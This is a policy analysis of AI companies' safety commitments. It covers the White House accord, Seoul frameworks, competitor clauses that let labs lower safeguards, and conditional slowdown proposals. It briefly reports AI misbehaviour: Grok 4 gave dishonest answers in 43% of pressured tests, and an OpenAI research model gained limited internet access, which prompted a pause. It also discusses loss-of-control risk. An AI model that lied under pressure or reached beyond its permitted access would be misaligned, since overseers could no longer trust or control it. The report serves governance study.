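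Developers had already interpreted promises of outside testing loosely before the Seoul summit. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico found in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

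Even on the loosest reasonable reading, the Seoul commitments require a signatory to publish a framework, state some kind of threshold, describe what it will do when a model reaches it, and give reasons when it changes its approach. Outsiders can see when a company has failed to do these things. But that reading leaves the company to decide almost everything that determines how safe a model is, including how high the threshold is and how good the safeguards are.

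### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It came together quickly. Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing, according to a source quoted in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026).

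Under the accord, each company "should implement" four layers of oversight. In technical standards, "shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The accord has no penalty, no government enforcer and no duty to publish what the auditors find. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that its AI task force had agreed with the six companies. The last column of the table gives these dates, from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The readings illustrate how far apart two compliant companies could be.

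| Layer | Strict reading | Loose reading | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls that can halt training or a release | Monitoring whose alerts nobody has to act on | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Staff independent of the product side, with power to block a release | Existing safety staff under a new name | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
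| External auditor | An expert firm with full access to models and records | Any firm, reviewing documents the company selects | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Directors who can order changes | Directors who receive a report | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is most specific about controls. Companies should "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model (alignment is how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes this as protection against "unintended system access". Duball traces the concern to a recent hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, over which plaintiffs are suing OpenAI. But each company decides how much power is enough, and in January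 each will also write its own "minimum" standards.

That limits what anyone can learn from an audit. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. If one company aims to block 99% of dangerous requests and blocks 97%, while another aims for 80% and blocks 85%, the auditor would fault the first and pass the second, although the first is much safer. If neither publishes its audit, nobody outside can see the difference. The companies have also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company that has signed a contract by 31 December has met the deadline even if the audit never ends.

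Audit firms have objected to the lack of rules for auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Both writers work for firms that sell such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. Their argument still makes sense, because auditors face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies. If an AI company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who asks awkward questions may lose the work to one who doesn't.

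Defenders mostly present the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Trump argued against outside inspection on practical grounds, saying the models are very complex and would be hard for anyone to come in and examine. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. The accord fits the administration's general approach, since the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

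Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects that approach. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the signatories, also sounded unsure, saying on the day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

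The December deadlines give the defenders some support. Within ten weeks of signing, six rivals had moved from a list of things they should do to promises with dates, which companies quietly abandoning a pledge would be unlikely to do. But the deadlines only require each company to have a team, an auditor and a committee, and a company can meet them all without making any model safer. The audits will be better evidence if people outside the companies can read them.

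### Is an "experimental" model a public release?

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and within days made it available to free users of its Gemini app. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In the White House pledge of July 2023, Google had promised reports for "all new significant model public releases".

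Google's reading depended on how it labelled the release. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and meant to gather feedback, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model's safety. Critics thought that a model anyone could use was a public release, even if Google called it experimental.

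Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller account on 28 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called the first document meagre and saw it as part of a race to the bottom on transparency. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments as well. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's institute, had checked the model. The dispute remained unresolved because nobody had the authority to settle it.

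Google has a stronger case than its critics on the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for reports on individual models, but a weaker one on the 2023 text. "Public release" in ordinary English includes a free app with a very large audience, and safety information is most useful to outsiders when people start using a model. But the 2023 pledge set no deadline either, so critics can call Google's report late only by assuming it was due on the day of release.

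Three weeks after Gemini's release, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This argument depended on the meaning of "frontier", whereas Google had relied on the meaning of "release" to get around the same kind of report. Both companies published less than a strict reader would have expected, but neither said it was following the other.

### Does a draft count as a framework?

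Elon Musk's company xAI met the Paris deadline in a sense by publishing an eight-page draft framework in February 2025. In the draft, it said it would issue a revised version within three months, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, calculated to mean by 10 May. The group also pointed out that the draft covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing, and did not explain, as paragraph III of the Seoul commitments requires, how the company would choose and apply safeguards.

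May 10 passed without comment from xAI on its official channels. In July it released Grok 4, a leading model at the time, without a published safety report, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late, along with a model card for Grok 4. By then it had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, so it is hard to say whether the critics or the European rules prompted the release, or whether the work simply took that long.

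On a strict reading, xAI broke the Seoul promise in February, because its draft applied to none of its models and so did not show how it was managing their risks. On a looser reading, it published a framework on time and improved it later. The three-month target is easier to judge, since xAI chose the date itself and missed it.

The final version sets numerical limits, which many frameworks lack, but a precise limit can still be lenient. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI used a benchmark called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure says things it does not hold to be true. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% for release, and Grok 4 scored 43%. Anyone can check that xAI kept to its rule, but the rule permits a model that lies in almost half of these tests.

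### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it did so as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model had reached that level. The company added safeguards against the model's misuse for hacking.

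The dispute was about a different danger, that the model itself might act against the wishes of its users or its maker. The Midas Project argued that the framework requires safeguards against this for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had called the framework's wording ambiguous and had said that these safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

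Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed California's AI safety law, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said that its tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed. The case mattered more than the earlier ones because California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

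OpenAI's position here depended on two decisions. It decided that the rule had a second condition, and then that the model did not meet it. It based the second decision on proxy evaluations, which are indirect tests used in place of a direct measure of autonomy. A company that reads its rule narrowly and then uses its own imperfect tests to decide whether the rule applies has a lot of discretion, even if it is honest at both steps. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed its reading in the safety report, which is how critics learned of it, though a company that disclosed less would have drawn less criticism.

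OpenAI could have resolved the ambiguity by amending the passage before the release. But that would have meant rewriting its framework just before applying it to a model, which has its own problems.

### When a company rewrites the rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The 2023 version required the stronger ASL-3 safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it triggers more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but does not itself require those safeguards.

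Anthropic had come to see these skills more as a warning sign on the way to more dangerous abilities than as a danger that called for ASL-3 immediately. It did not cite any competitor's behaviour as a reason for the change. The same revision replaced the old trigger with a later one, a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher or greatly speed up AI progress.

The next change was narrower. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, but it already did not cover theft by employees working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", broadly those who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. It presented this as refining which attackers the standard covered. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

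Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the exclusion could cover a large number of employees. Anthropic's original reason for excluding state attackers was that a model at this level would not add much to what a state can already do. That reasoning is weaker for insiders, who could sell the weights to someone the model would help far more. But defending against trusted staff is among the hardest problems in security, and a company may not find out which parts of its standard are realistic until it tries to meet them.

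Timing alone therefore doesn't show whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because it wanted a weaker rule. A company learns most about a rule when the rule is about to bind it, which is also when it has most to gain from weakening it. Three other signs help. A company that has learned something can point to evidence that outsiders could check, such as a test result that changed its view of the risk. It can say what now protects against the danger the old rule covered. And over several revisions, some of its discoveries should have made its rules stricter, since there is no reason for all of its early mistakes to have been on the side of caution. The 2024 change does fairly well on the second sign because of the new threshold. The 2025 change does poorly on it because Anthropic didn't replace what it removed with an equivalent protection.

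Other companies' revisions have gone in both directions. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its framework, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other policies. That September, Google DeepMind moved the other way and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two categories are not identical, but they are similar enough that new research alone was probably not pushing companies toward one answer.

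A company acting in good faith may still loosen its rules more often than it tightens them. A rule that is too strict delays a release or costs money, so people inside the company notice and ask for a change. If a rule is too lax, nothing happens until somebody is harmed, which may take years when the danger is severe but rare. A company that corrects only the mistakes it notices will drift toward weaker rules, even if it isn't copying a rival or trying to cut corners. If several companies do this at once, their frameworks could all become less demanding, which would look much like a race to outsiders.

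## When may a company lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones?

Some companies' frameworks contain a competitor clause that lets them loosen their safeguards, usually when a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker protection. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of the thirteen developers with published frameworks in October 2025 compared their models' risks with those of rivals' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

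The argument for such a clause is that if anyone can get help with a weapon from one company's unguarded model, filters on another company's equally capable model prevent fewer attacks than before but cost just as much. In other industries, though, comparison with existing products usually raises standards. A principle in European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

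### How the clauses entered the frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic could use AI to help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote a much broader provision that ordinary competition could trigger. If another developer had crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards because doing so would add only a small amount to the total risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

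OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, had no such clause. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show this, a condition OpenAI said was meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this clause.

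The same framework also lets rivals' weaker safeguards affect OpenAI's in a less conspicuous way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of how well those rivals protect them. A rival's poorly guarded model could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient. The rule about staying more protective does not apply to this judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

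In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its rules for accepting a risk make no allowance for rivals' weaker safeguards. But OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework that August, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used the existing framework to judge that Astra had crossed that threshold. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a new framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI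 could use the rewrite to drop or tighten the competitor clause.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not compare its models with rivals'. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but kept a weaker form of the idea. It still argued that some safeguards help society much less unless the whole industry applies them, and said it might lower its recommended security levels if publicly available models with similar abilities had weaker security.

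All six companies either broadened an old clause or adopted wording of this kind between October 2024 and April 2025. Imitation may explain part of this. OpenAI was reading its rivals' frameworks, since in footnotes to its April 2025 version it acknowledges a parallel with Anthropic's reporting system and says Meta's framework informed its choice of risks to track. However, four of the six texts appeared in February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due, and several companies could have thought of the same problem independently. Google DeepMind later deleted its wording, which is weak evidence against a steady slide toward weaker commitments.

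### Thresholds that follow the market

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with rival models when they judge how dangerous it is, and Williams and colleagues found no detailed justification for this in the companies' frameworks. Under the "uniquely enable" test in Meta's February 2025 framework, an equally capable rival model could keep Meta's own from ever counting as "critical". The strictest safeguards would then never be required, so Meta would not have to lower any.

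Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search. Those existing tools could include rivals' models, though Amazon did not make this clear.

The date of the baseline makes a large difference. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, and Anthropic's 2026 policy also uses a fixed baseline, suggesting that some abilities be compared with the best AI models of 2023. Microsoft's baseline rises whenever anyone releases a better model, so the same abilities look less dangerous over time. The descriptions of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in this section come from GovAI's October 2025 review. Google DeepMind and Meta have since published or updated fuller frameworks, so their current wording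 may differ.

### Three companies under OpenAI's clause

Suppose three companies have equally capable models, all above a dangerous threshold, and their safeguards score 8, 5 and 2 out of 10. If the two stricter companies both have OpenAI's clause, then once the third releases its model, each of them can lower its safeguards to just above 2 without breaking a promise, provided it meets the conditions.

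This would pass all three tests for downward convergence. The spread between the companies would fall from 6 to almost nothing, and they would meet at the laxest level. The companies would also have to announce the change, so outsiders would know they had followed the lax company.

OpenAI's rule about staying more protective prevents companies that rely on the clause from undercutting the lax company, which could otherwise cite them as a reason to cut further. Any further fall therefore has to start with the lax company. If that company drops to 1, the others may follow to just above 1. Meta's test does not require a company to stay above its rival. If the lax company's model already makes a catastrophe possible, the strict company's model does not "uniquely enable" it, whether its safeguards score 8 or 0.

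### What a company would have to establish

OpenAI's clause applies only if lowering safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk, and Anthropic's 2024 version rested on a similar assumption. Williams and colleagues identify three things a company would have to establish before relying on that assumption.

The company must show that the rival's model has crossed the threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company judging a rival's model may have only the rival's publicity and test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Developers have sometimes tested one another's models, which helps.

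The company must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and different techniques can protect equally well, so a company that sees no familiar filter may wrongly conclude that there is no protection. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's standard for High-capability models "super vague" and found that it did not make clear how much assurance would be enough. If OpenAI cannot say how protective its own safeguards are, it will struggle to prove that they are still more protective than a rival's.

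Finally, the company must show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk, and it has to decide for itself what "meaningfully" means. A company with an independent 80% chance of being right on each of the three points would be right on all of them only about half the time. Competition makes the errors worse, because overestimating a rival's model and underestimating its safeguards both favour lowering safeguards, which is the cheaper decision.

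Whether total risk rises also depends on the kind of risk. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would all have to hold for a company to lower its safeguards without raising the risk of misuse. Malicious users must know that the rival's model is easier to misuse, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose that in the example above a safeguard score of 8 means a company stops 80% of misuse attempts, and that 100 people try. If they all go to the lax company, 80 succeed, whatever the other two companies do. Suppose instead that 60 go there, while 20 use the strict company's model and 20 the middle company's because those are the ones they know. Then 48 succeed with the lax model, 10 with the middle one and 4 with the strict one, a total of 62. If the two stricter companies lower their scores to about 2, the total rises to about 80.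 The clause would have increased successful misuse by 29%, even though both companies could point to a rival whose safeguards were at least as weak.

Accidents increase even more predictably, because they depend on how many people use each model. Suppose the strict company has 50 million users, the middle one 30 million and the lax one 20 million, and each point by which a company's safeguards fall short of 10 harms one user per million. The companies harm 410 people in total at first, and 800 once all three have safeguards at 2. OpenAI's clause covers only catastrophic harm, so it excludes most accidents of this kind, such as bad medical advice, but the same arithmetic applies to any framework that covers them.

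The argument is riskiest when applied to loss of control. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2%, and they might also help each other. OpenAI's clause does cover AI that improves itself. A strict reader would conclude that a dangerous system elsewhere never justifies building a second one.

If the conditions are read strictly, the two stricter companies could relax only a few safeguards, such as a filter that determined attackers already avoid by going elsewhere. A loose reading would let both companies lower their safeguards most of the way to 2.

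A company that used its clause could also face lawsuits. It could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because it would have recognised the danger, protected people against it and then removed the protection. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

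### Sudden and gradual erosion

Companies could erode standards together even if each assessed every rival perfectly. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. In the first, a sudden race to the bottom, one company abandons the norm and several others lower their safeguards at about the same time to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The example of 8, 5 and 2 is a race of this kind.

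Safeguards can erode gradually without any company breaking its commitments. Each company makes a change that it judges too small to matter, and the changes add up. If each cut to safeguards raises total risk by 5%, ten cuts raise it by 63% and twenty cuts by 165%, even though each may have passed its company's test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this "risk creep".

Outsiders would have more trouble noticing gradual erosion than a sudden fall, which produces a burst of announcements and visibly narrows the gaps between companies. If the erosion is gradual, all the companies might loosen their safeguards at a similar rate, so the gaps would stay the same and each change would look like routine maintenance. A fixed baseline is a partial defence because it counts every increase in risk since a given date. A company that compares each model only with what is available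 now leaves out the earlier increases. OpenAI's thresholds have a fixed baseline, but its competitor clause refers to the current level of risk.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0. In the new version, it argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

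Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. The company had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer studies gave ambiguous results, and the company had more powerful models by the time they finished. The US government had meanwhile shifted its priorities toward competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards also seemed out of reach for a company acting alone. The research organisation RAND has described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

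Williams and Freund mention another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's assessment of the new policy. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund also point out that the promise to pause was never fully unilateral, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to go ahead if its rivals were careless. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if rivals were laxer, whereas it now starts from a lower level and will raise it only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Regardless of what rivals do, it will keep at least its current ASL-3 safeguards, publish goals for improving them, and regularly report on its models' risks. It has moved more demanding measures, such as protecting model weights from theft by hostile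 states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's change is only partial evidence of downward convergence. The company weakened its promises about future models but kept its existing safeguards. It was also responding to what it expected others to do, rather than to an identifiable move of the kind its old clause described. By its own account, no careless rival had yet overtaken a paused developer. Players in the minimum-effort game similarly choose a low effort because they doubt that the rest of the group will choose a high one. But Anthropic gave rivals' behaviour as its main reason, so better knowledge of the risks cannot fully explain the change.

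### The same three companies under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Later versions redefined two capability thresholds and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, more power over external reviews. The changelog lists no change to the commitments about competitors.

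Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) contains those commitments in Appendix A. Two of them concern only "highly capable" models, meaning AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that contributed to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Suppose Anthropic is the middle company, with a safeguard score of 5, and a company needs a score of 7 to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

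| Situation | Rivals' scores | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|---|
| One rival is weak | 8 and 2 | No duty to match the stronger rival |
| All rivals are strong | 8 and 7 | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay development and release until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | 8 and 2 | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
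| Anthropic is clearly ahead of both rivals | Any | Make a strong argument for safety, and delay until it can or until it loses its lead |

In the first row, the lax company releases Anthropic from the whole commitment, which applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* the relevant competitors can make a strong argument for safety. If there were five such competitors and each was 90% likely to provide that evidence, independently of the others, there would be only a 59% chance that the commitment applied. A careful company that kept its safeguards secret could also release Anthropic from it. A lax company that was years from building a highly capable model would not count as a relevant competitor.

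By the same logic, the lax company can do more good than any other by improving. If it rose from 2 to 7, Anthropic would have to rise from 5 and delay its models until it had, though the wording leaves unclear how far. A strict reading would require Anthropic to match its strongest rival, at 8, and a loose one only its weakest, at 7.

The provision in the third row can raise safeguards. If the strict company develops a better filter that Anthropic could copy for a similar price, Anthropic has promised to make "a significant effort" to reach that standard, whatever the lax company's score. The middle company could therefore rise from 5 to 8 on that safeguard. But Anthropic does not have to delay anything while it tries, so it could release several models before it succeeds. The provision also does not cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic much more than they cost the rival, which may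 include some of the most useful ones.

When a rival is lax, OpenAI's clause could lower the scores from 8, 5 and 2 to roughly 2, 2 and 2, while Anthropic's policy would leave them unchanged. Anthropic's policy is better in the short run, but a score of 5 offers less protection as models grow more capable, and Anthropic may justify releasing a riskier model partly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

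Anthropic has set rules for arguing that a rival's weaker safeguards justify lowering its own. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of going ahead, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy. These rules let more people see the reasoning, but they do not set a level of risk at which Anthropic may not go ahead.

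### Critics' replies

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while publishing a report that calls the risk too high and explains why the company is going ahead will probably draw less.

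Some critics also challenge the claim that a lone pause achieves nothing. If a leading company stopped because it considered its own technology too dangerous, governments and rivals would have credible evidence of the danger and might act together. Anthropic assumes that the others would carry on. Neither side can prove its case, since no leading company has stopped for long enough to test it. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

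Some critics felt misled. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic let people believe its promise was binding and did not correct them, despite the clause in the footnote. Critics also feared that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken their promises without adding risk reports like its new ones. If that happens, it will be better evidence of imitation than anything in Anthropic's own revision, because the order of events will be clear.

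If careful companies cannot act alone, Anthropic's reasoning implies that it should push hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund thought it had not pushed hard enough. They proposed modest commitments it could have made unilaterally, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. Anthropic also still reviews most of its own work, because its policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances.

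In the end they preferred the new policy to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that it added little to the risk even when that was false. A weaker but honest promise avoids that incentive. The drawback is that even a promise a company might not keep can make its staff work harder on safeguards. Anthropic credits the old policy with spurring it to build the ASL-3 protections on time.

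### Slowing down if others do

In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to argue for the opposite kind of conditional promise, in which companies would agree to be more cautious if others were too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, had all publicly endorsed the idea within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

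Amodei set a limit on how far democratic countries could slow down. He argued that they could afford to give up only as much time as American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Suppose the lead is six months. If American companies progressed at half their normal speed and Chinese ones did not slow down, the lead would last a year. At two-thirds speed it would last eighteen months. A slowdown on these terms would buy safety researchers some time, but the least willing country would decide how much. (It might buy more if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, since they would then slow down too.)

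David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they refused, their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies. The challenge is a good test of sincerity for a company with a comfortable lead, but in a close race a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to lose by slowing first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current places.

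GovAI's three questions also apply in reverse, to a company deciding whether to slow down. It needs to know which rivals are close enough to matter, whether they are really slowing down, and whether the slowdown would reduce total risk if some refused to join. If two of the three companies in the example would slow down only if all three did, and the lax company refuses, nobody slows down. If each of the two needed only one partner, they could slow down together, but the lax company would then gain on them and might end up ahead with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic described this danger in February, and a conditional promise does not remove it.

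OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to pause, and it has said that pausing hurt it competitively. The pause shows that a leading company can stop on its own when it sees a specific problem, but twelve days is too short to show whether a company would accept a long delay.

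OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, came on 30 November and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and suggested that the first check should be how well people can monitor a model. It proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. But OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a company would need to pass the check, so a reluctant company could dispute both before it had to slow down.

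Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has also said pacing does not mean stopping, and that he backed shared standards and independent auditors. Both companies now want governments involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action among developers with government measures to change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation in November alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. The principles that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* include evaluators working inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely. Resident evaluators would fill the largest gap in these conditional promises by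 letting a company find out whether its rivals had slowed down without taking their word for it.

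## Have AI companies' commitments and practices converged downward?

Competitor clauses allow companies to loosen their safeguards together, but that doesn't mean they have done so. Three groups of researchers have scored the companies since 2023. One looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their White House promises, one graded the wording of their safety frameworks, and one graded a mixture of promises and practice. None set out to test for downward convergence, but their scores give some idea of whether the companies converged, and whether they did so upward or downward.

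### Did companies do what they told the White House?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the 2023 pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 signatories on every indicator, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

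OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple met four (13%), and the average was 53%. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, the highest and lowest scores were still 70 percentage points apart.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Some of the eleven hardly build models of their own, and a company that guards its weights well has reason to keep the details secret. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, so a company can evidently publish something about its security. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made content, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

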